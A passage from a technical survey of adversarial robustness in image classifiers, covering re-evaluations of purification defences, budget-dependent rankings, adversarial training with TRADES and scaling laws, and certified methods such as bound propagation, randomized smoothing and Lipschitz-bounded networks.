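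Purification is also hard to test because it combines the problems that Athalye and colleagues identified. It is random and can take hundreds of steps, so the gradient requires a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues re-evaluated diffusion-based purification in 2025 and found that its robustness collapsed once they computed the gradient correctly and ran the defence enough times. A team led by Xiao independently reached the same conclusion.

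Earlier tests often ran the randomised defence only once on each altered picture. If a picture fools the defence in 30% of runs, the attack will usually fail in a single run, but an attacker who can submit the picture ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A defender can respond by running the defence many times and taking a majority vote, which the same picture would almost never fool. Kassis and colleagues reportedly defeated the majority-vote versions too, so repeated submission cannot fully explain their success.

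Talluri gives no accuracy figures for these re-evaluations, and the survey has at least one error. Talluri writes that AutoAttack's reductions were more than 10 points "in most cases", but they were that large for only 13 of more than 50 models. The conclusion about purification is still plausible because it matches what happened to PixelDefend.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) describe a new purification defence in *NADD*. It adds more noise than earlier methods, then steers the cleaned picture back towards the original. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 2 points better than the previous best purification method. Cleaning a picture takes 1.08 seconds, compared with about 47 seconds for one earlier method. They also claim to beat adversarial training, but several adversarially trained ImageNet models have scored above 50% under AutoAttack at the same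 budget. The difference may come from the size of the classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues say their defence does not depend on masked gradients. Given the record of earlier purification methods, other researchers should test that claim with attacks designed for this defence before anyone relies on the 44.23% figure.

Masking can also appear without a special component. Talluri reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found it in classifiers trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, but only with some training settings, such as certain batch sizes and learning rates. A developer can therefore mask the gradient by accident and get a high score on an ordinary PGD test. Li and colleagues proposed remedies including adding random noise to the training images.

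### One budget or many

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to ranking models at a single budget. They use attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each picture, so one set of runs estimates robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes found for five pictures are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 steps out of 255, estimated robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 10.

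In an AutoAttack ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places as the ℓ2 budget varied. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied. A model's leaderboard position therefore depends partly on the budget the organisers chose.

The choice of norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 model that did best across all ℓ∞ budgets kept 66.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the same model kept only 7.8% accuracy at a budget of 12, because it had been trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

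Scionis and colleagues also built their own combination of attacks. They used 17 models to decide how much computation each attack should get, then compared the combination with AutoAttack on 13 other models, using the standard budgets.

| Norm | Models on which the new combination did at least as well | Average difference in measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
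| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. For one ImageNet model under ℓ2, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the new combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack overstated the model's robustness by almost 5 points. Under ℓ∞, the norm most researchers use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The close agreement under ℓ∞ suggests that more attacks of the same kind would lower the leading scores very little. It is weaker evidence about defences that mask gradients, because every attack in the new combination needs a gradient. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't test such defences faithfully.

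More searching can only lower an estimate of robustness, so a short test can sometimes rule out a new defence. If the new defence already scores worse after 4,000 queries per image than an older one does after 12,000, further queries will not raise its score. But the older defence's score is also an upper bound, and a new attack might lower it.

### What a credible claim contains

Athalye and colleagues give a model sentence for a robustness claim: 90% accuracy when ℓ∞ changes are at most 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. Other researchers can test that. "Robust to adversarial examples" gives them nothing to test. Taken together, the audits and benchmarks suggest that a developer should provide:

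- The dataset, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. The attacker should at least know the network's design and training method and be able to query it, and the test should not limit the attacker's computing time artificially.
- The result of a standard test such as AutoAttack, as a minimum.
- The result of an adaptive attack on the finished defence. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the attack has to change too.
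- A picture-by-picture count, in which a picture fails if any of the attacks succeeds on it.
- Evidence that the attacks had finished improving. For one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used 10 random starts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero.
- Accuracy at several budgets and, if the developer claims general robustness, under several norms.
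- For a random defence, the number of runs per picture and the rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. In their tests of random resizing, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong 10 times out of 10.
- The code and the trained model, so that others can attack them.

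## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier during training and trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. It kept 47% accuracy in a 2018 audit that broke most of the other defenses tested, and nearly every leading robust classifier since then has used some version of it.

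### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one problem inside another:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the largest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked image. One step for a CIFAR-10 network, with typical settings, goes like this:

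1. Take a batch of, say, 1,024 training images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting change within the budget of 8/255. Then run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of 2/255, against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

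Adversarial training has to generate new adversarial examples each time the weights change, because examples made for an earlier version of the network would only partly transfer to the new one.

If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the classifier on that image. But PGD finds a harmful change without proving that it is the most harmful one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee of robustness.

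In the invented task of telling cats from dogs by ears and texture, the linear classifier that does best under attack weights texture about 0.9 times as heavily as ears, instead of 40 times. Accuracy under attack rises from about 33% to 81%, while clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%. A later section examines this loss.

### Why it costs so much

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure the cost in forward passes. One forward pass is the computation that turns an image into scores. An ordinary training step costs about 3: a forward pass, plus a backward pass of about 2 to get the gradient for the weights. For adversarial training with the TRADES loss, explained below, they count:

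- 20 for the ten attack steps. Each needs a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass, which computes the gradient only for the pixels.
- 1 for the scores of the unaltered image.
- 6 for the weight update, which uses both the unaltered and the attacked image.

The total is 27, nine times the computation of an ordinary training step. By the same accounting, the original method with 7 attack steps and no TRADES totals 17, nearly six times as much as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, which further increases the computation required.

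Some researchers save time by training with a one-step attack. This can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train large networks for as long as they can, because longer training rarely harms accuracy on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training greatly reduces robust accuracy on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

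In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), for example, a CIFAR-10 network reached its best robust accuracy, 54.6%, after 86 passes through the training data. After 400 passes, robust accuracy had fallen to 44.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 2 points. In a similar run, robust accuracy ended up nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images, so the network had largely memorised how to resist attacks on those training images.

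The usual remedy for overfitting in adversarial training is early stopping. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them at intervals during training and keeps the version of the network that classifies the attacked images most accurately. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies and found that none of them alone clearly did better than early stopping.

Researchers still debate why robust accuracy falls late in adversarial training, but a common view is that 50,000 images are too few to learn robustness from. Wang and colleagues' results support this. When they added 100,000 artificial images, robust accuracy still fell by 5.4 points between its best and final values, but with 500,000 it did not fall.

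### TRADES, term by term

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) start from a simple sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed change can flip the answer. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on unaltered inputs and 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

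The TRADES method gives each error its own term in the loss. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the classifier's answer, the loss is

φ(f(x) · y) + the largest φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) over all x′ within ε of x

Here φ is a function that is large for negative numbers and small for positive ones. The first term is large when the score of the unaltered image has the wrong sign. The second is large when the scores of the unaltered and the attacked image have opposite signs, so that the decision boundary runs between them. Reducing the second term pushes the boundary away from the data. λ sets the balance between the two terms. As λ becomes very large, the result approaches an ordinary classifier, and as it becomes very small, the classifier moves towards giving every input the same label.

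With more than two labels, the loss becomes

cross-entropy of the unaltered image + β × the largest KL divergence between the predictions for x and x′

as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the network gives a frog a 90% probability of being a frog, and an attack lowers this to 60%, with one other label taking the rest. The first term is about 0.11. The divergence is 0.23 or 0.31, depending on which list comes first, so with the common setting β = 5 the second term contributes at least ten times as much as the first.

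The second term does not contain the correct label, so a misclassified image adds nothing to it as long as the wrong answer stays the same under attack. Only the first term pushes the network towards the correct answer. The objective of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, applies the correct label directly to the attacked image.

Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, against 47% for the best earlier defence. These figures predate AutoAttack, the standard test, which usually gives lower ones. A larger β doesn't always increase robustness. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.9 points and did not improve robust accuracy.

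### Extra and generated images

Scores have risen considerably since Mądry and colleagues trained their network. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 50,000 images, early stopping | 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Original images, larger network | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
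| 100 million images from an older diffusion model | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 50 million images from a newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images, sizes chosen by scaling laws | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network design with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Most of the rise came from more training images. Some researchers added real photographs from outside CIFAR-10, which had brought the best score to 66.58% by early 2023. Others generated new images with diffusion models. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-10 alone and generated images class by class, so each one already had a label. For their set of one million, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. Original images made up 20% to 30% of each training batch, and the rest were generated.

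Robust accuracy depends a good deal on the quality of the generated pictures. Networks of the same design reached 63.4% robust accuracy with either one million pictures from the newer diffusion model or 100 million from the older one, although people can't tell the two models' pictures apart. When Wang and colleagues cut the newer model's generation process from 20 steps to 5, the pictures' statistics were clearly worse and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

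A generator trained on the same 50,000 images can help because it can supply endless plausible variants of them, which are much harder to memorise than a fixed set. It can't add information about cats that the original images lack.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect generated images, the formula is

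loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

The formulas implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and that networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues then used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size, which scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old one. Their best network trained on 500 million examples, drawn from 300 million different generated images with some original ones mixed in. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the network scored 73.71%.

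The fitted ceiling on robust accuracy is about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Getting close to it would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

The ceiling is much less certain than the practical advice. It is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude, and to a quality of generated image that no real generator has reached. It also covers only one family of networks, WideResNets, trained with one recipe. A different design could have a different ceiling, and later results suggest that design matters. A WideResNet had scored 70.69% with 50 million generated images, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 71.31% with the same images.

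### Do the remaining images fool people too?

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute part of the ceiling to attacks that change an image's true label, so that even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong. To check this, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

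By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a recognisable picture of something else. The rest were unclear.

The claim therefore holds for a little over a quarter of the network's failures. Invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 points missing from its score. The other 19 points come from images that the raters could still label but the network could not. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5%.

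Even the 727 may be too many. The raters averaged about 64% on the attacked images and some 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, so they mislabeled at least one in ten of the originals. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The researchers partly acknowledge that three raters from their own team are a small and not very independent sample.

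They estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, very close to the fitted ceiling. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The two figures also measure different things, since the ceiling is extrapolated to unlimited training while the human estimate depends on attacks against one existing network. Attacks on a better network would produce different images. The agreement between the figures is encouraging but could be partly coincidence.

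### Leading scores and newer methods

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* analysed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models dated 2018 to 2024. A WideResNet with MeanSparse had the highest robust accuracy, 75.28%, and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by blocking small deviations of its internal features from their average, which reduces the effect of an attacker's small changes. This can also flatten the gradient, so part of MeanSparse's 1.6-point gain could come from gradient masking, although AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradient.

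Newer work has raised the scores of smaller networks without passing that figure. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use the diffusion model to guide the classifier's training as well as to generate training images. When the classifier trains on an attacked image, an extra loss term pulls its internal representation towards the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added.

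| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | original images | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| | with teacher | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million generated images | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| | with teacher | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| | with teacher | 76.30% | 56.42% |

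The ImageNet perturbation budget is 4/255, half the budget for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the teacher helped most when there were no generated images, presumably because the teacher and the generated images provide some of the same benefit. The 0.7-point gain in the fourth row is small but probably real, since Wang and colleagues found that repeated training runs of one network differed by only about 0.1 points.

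A further test suggests that the teacher is useful because it learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a network of similar design that had only learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the score without a teacher.

A large dataset without adversarial training helps much less. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style, with no perturbation budget. The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, and about 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these trends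 do not cleanly separate the two causes. None of the attacks used gradients, so the results don't show how the models would fare against PGD.

### Changes the classifier was not trained on

The inner problem searches only a chosen set of changes, so the loss doesn't train the network to resist changes outside that set. Any protection against those other changes has to be measured. Huang and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and also tested them on ℓ2 changes of 0.5.

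| Network | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| Modified WideResNet | 71.07% | 68.71% |
| Vision transformer | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| Vision transformer with teacher | 72.03% | 73.68% |

Much of the protection carries over, since an ordinary network would score close to 0% on either test. But when Wang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet design against ℓ2 changes, it scored 84.86% under the ℓ2 budget, 15 points more than the network in the first row. A higher ℓ∞ score can also come with a lower ℓ2 score, as in the second row. On ImageNet, two networks whose ℓ∞ scores were within about half a point of each other differed by 7 points under ℓ2.

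Protection is much weaker against changes concentrated in a few places. A network trained for 8/255 may face changes of that size to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a total of about 96 when each value runs from 0 to 1. The leading ℓ∞ model in the tests by Scionis and colleagues did so badly under the ℓ1 norm, with a total change of at most 12, because the attacker could concentrate that change in a few values, enough to turn four pixels from black to white. The total was an eighth of that in training, but individual values could change by up to 32 times as much.

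A patch also changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the same weakness should apply. Developers can train against patches by including them in the inner problem, but the protection may still be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks coped better with masks of new shapes, but not with masks of new colours. Six people shown similar masks labelled more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every mask strength.

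Accuracy falls gradually as a perturbation budget of the same kind grows. The WideResNet in the table had an accuracy of 93.25% on clean inputs, 89.71% at 2/255 and 70.69% at 8/255. It lost about 1.8 percentage points per 1/255 up to 2/255, and about 3.2 points per 1/255 from there to 8/255. At the latter rate, its accuracy would be about 45% at 16/255, but the true figure is probably lower because the decline was getting steeper.

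## Certified robustness

A classifier that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a stated distance. The proof also covers attacks that have not been invented yet, provided they stay within that distance, because it does not depend on how an attacker finds δ.

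The proof shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about x, a certificate only guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. A program that answers "frog" for every picture has an unlimited certificate on all of them. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least ε. The frog program would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test pictures are frogs.

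Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 pictures correctly, a proof covers 600 of them, and attacks fool the classifier on another 150. True robust accuracy is then between 60% and 70%, because it is unknown whether the classifier is robust on the remaining 100 correctly labeled pictures.

Researchers obtain certificates in three main ways. They can analyse an existing network, take a majority vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, or build a network whose sensitivity to input changes they know in advance.

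### Verification by hand

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.05

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 0.25 and the output is "cat". The attacker can change each input value by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1).

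The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2.
4. The score lies between 0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15 and 0.4 − 0 + 0.05 = 0.45.

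The range includes negative scores, so the method fails to prove robustness. But no input gives −0.15. The attacker can make h₁ equal 0 only at (0.5, 0.5), where h₂ is also 0, and can make h₂ equal 0.2 only at (0.7, 0.5), where h₁ is 0.2. The intervals don't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs, and in a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

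Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs instead of a single number. The input to h₁ is never negative here, so h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. The input to h₂, call it z, runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1, which joins its two end points. Substituting these gives

score ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − [0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1] + 0.05 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.45

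The right-hand side is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals −0.05. This is better than −0.15 but still not a proof.

The remaining error comes from the straight line, which is 0.1 too high at z = 0. Branch-and-bound removes it by splitting the problem in two:

- If z ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.05, which is at least 0.05.
- If z ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the score is 1.05 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.05.

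The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is "cat" for every allowed input. If a case had failed, the verifier would have split another neuron or looked for a real input with a negative score. The number of cases can double with every undecided neuron, so 20 such neurons could produce about a million cases and 50 about 10¹⁵. Good verifiers avoid checking most cases individually by discarding a group of cases as soon as a linear bound proves the group safe.

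### Why exact verification is hard

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every large case.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds. The pair ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) outputs 0 when a is 0 or 1 and a positive number when a is in between. A network that adds up one such neuron for each condition and one such pair for each variable can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution.

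The inputs range from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 around the point where every value is 0.5. A program that could quickly decide whether any allowed change brings the output to 0 could therefore quickly solve any such formula. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a test set built on this idea, with formulas of up to 100 variables. Its designer knows in advance which formulas have solutions, so the tests also catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

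### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, which took place in Lisbon. The sizes below come from the 2025 edition, in which seven tools competed on cloud machines of equal cost.

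| Test set | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The table lists problems that competing teams and other researchers proposed, whether or not any tool solved them. The VGG-16 test was in the extended track, for problems that fewer than half of the teams voted to include. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. The lattice networks can have tens of millions of weights because they have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the whole input range into small boxes.

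For ordinary image classifiers, the practical range is therefore a few million weights. In 2019, exact methods had not gone beyond networks of about 100,000 neuron outputs. The limits are still tight. The tools had 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 image, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that test, had dropped two of its original four networks to make it easier. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy, and their perturbation budget was 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

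The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the regular track, proving the required property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

Because verification does not make a network more robust, a developer who wants useful certificates usually also has to train the network to have tight bounds, for instance by adding the interval bounds to the loss. This training restricts what the network can learn. The developers of one early method reported that many of their networks' weights had become exactly zero.

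### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from any base classifier, f, without analysing the underlying network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), g labels a picture by adding random noise to it many times, using f to label each noisy copy, and returning the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ and is independent for each colour value.

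Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most common label. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

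The proof works because a small shift of the picture hardly moves the cloud of noisy copies. On a 224×224 photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, so a change of norm 1 is tiny by comparison. With two labels, the only known fact about f is that it gives label A to a share p_A of the cloud. Among all classifiers for which this is true, the one most vulnerable to a change δ has a straight boundary at right angles to δ. After the change, its share of votes for A is

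Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the top class's share of the vote falls in the worst case to 91% for a change of norm 0.5, to 63% for a change of norm 1, and to 50% at 1.16, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For a linear classifier, the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

The theorem holds for any classifier f, so it applies to networks far too large to verify. But f has to classify images accurately under heavy noise, and a network trained only on clean photographs usually doesn't. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images and measured how the noise level affects accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures.

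| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. Higher-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can average the noise out. Averaging each 4×4 block of pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by four.

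### How the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running f many times. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then replaced p_A with a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, and p_B with 1 minus that bound. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

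This correction is small when there are many samples. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.15. If 99 of 100 do, it falls from 1.16 to about 0.67.

The number of samples also sets a limit that no classifier can exceed. Suppose f always gives the same label, so that the true radius is infinite. After n identical answers, the program can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is then:

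| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Near the bottom of the table, ten times as much computation adds only about 0.3 to the radius. Doubling σ would double every radius but lower accuracy.

Certifying one picture with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program declined to answer on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it declined on 1%. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture to where the vote is nearly tied, which makes the system decline to answer rather than give a different label.

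### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

A developer can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead of training a classifier on noisy images. The denoiser can be a diffusion model, as in input purification. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as f.

Later attacks broke the robustness claims made for purification, which relied on earlier attacks having failed. Smoothing's guarantee instead relies on a theorem and a count of the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the denoiser.

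More denoising steps require more computation, since the program repeats the whole process for each noisy copy. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), earlier researchers used either one step or several and improved accuracy with the same guarantees. The paper extends the proof to denoising in many steps, where the output of earlier steps guides later ones. This process is harder to analyze because it adapts to the picture. The proof uses a method from differential privacy that limits how much a series of noisy outputs can reveal about its input.

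Denoised images also differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch by training the classifier with an adversarial objective. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points at radius 0.75 and 3.8 points at radius 1.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If a developer knows L for a network's scores, a certificate takes one line of arithmetic. In the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

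C = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The √2 is there because the top score can fall while its rival rises. If the list of scores moves a distance d, in the worst case each of the two changes by d/√2, which narrows the gap by √2 × d. A network with L = 1 and a gap of 0.5 therefore has a certified radius of 0.35. With L = 1, the standard radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 require gaps of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

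Every network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but the certificates for an ordinary network are usually too small to be useful. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L with little computation. For twenty layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is about a million, so a gap of 10 between the top two scores certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

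The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they change nothing and the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes, so researchers design layers for which the product is accurate.

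The usual choice is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. With suitable activation functions, the product of the constants is then 1 and the bound is tight. Developers keep the matrices orthogonal, or nearly so, in several ways:

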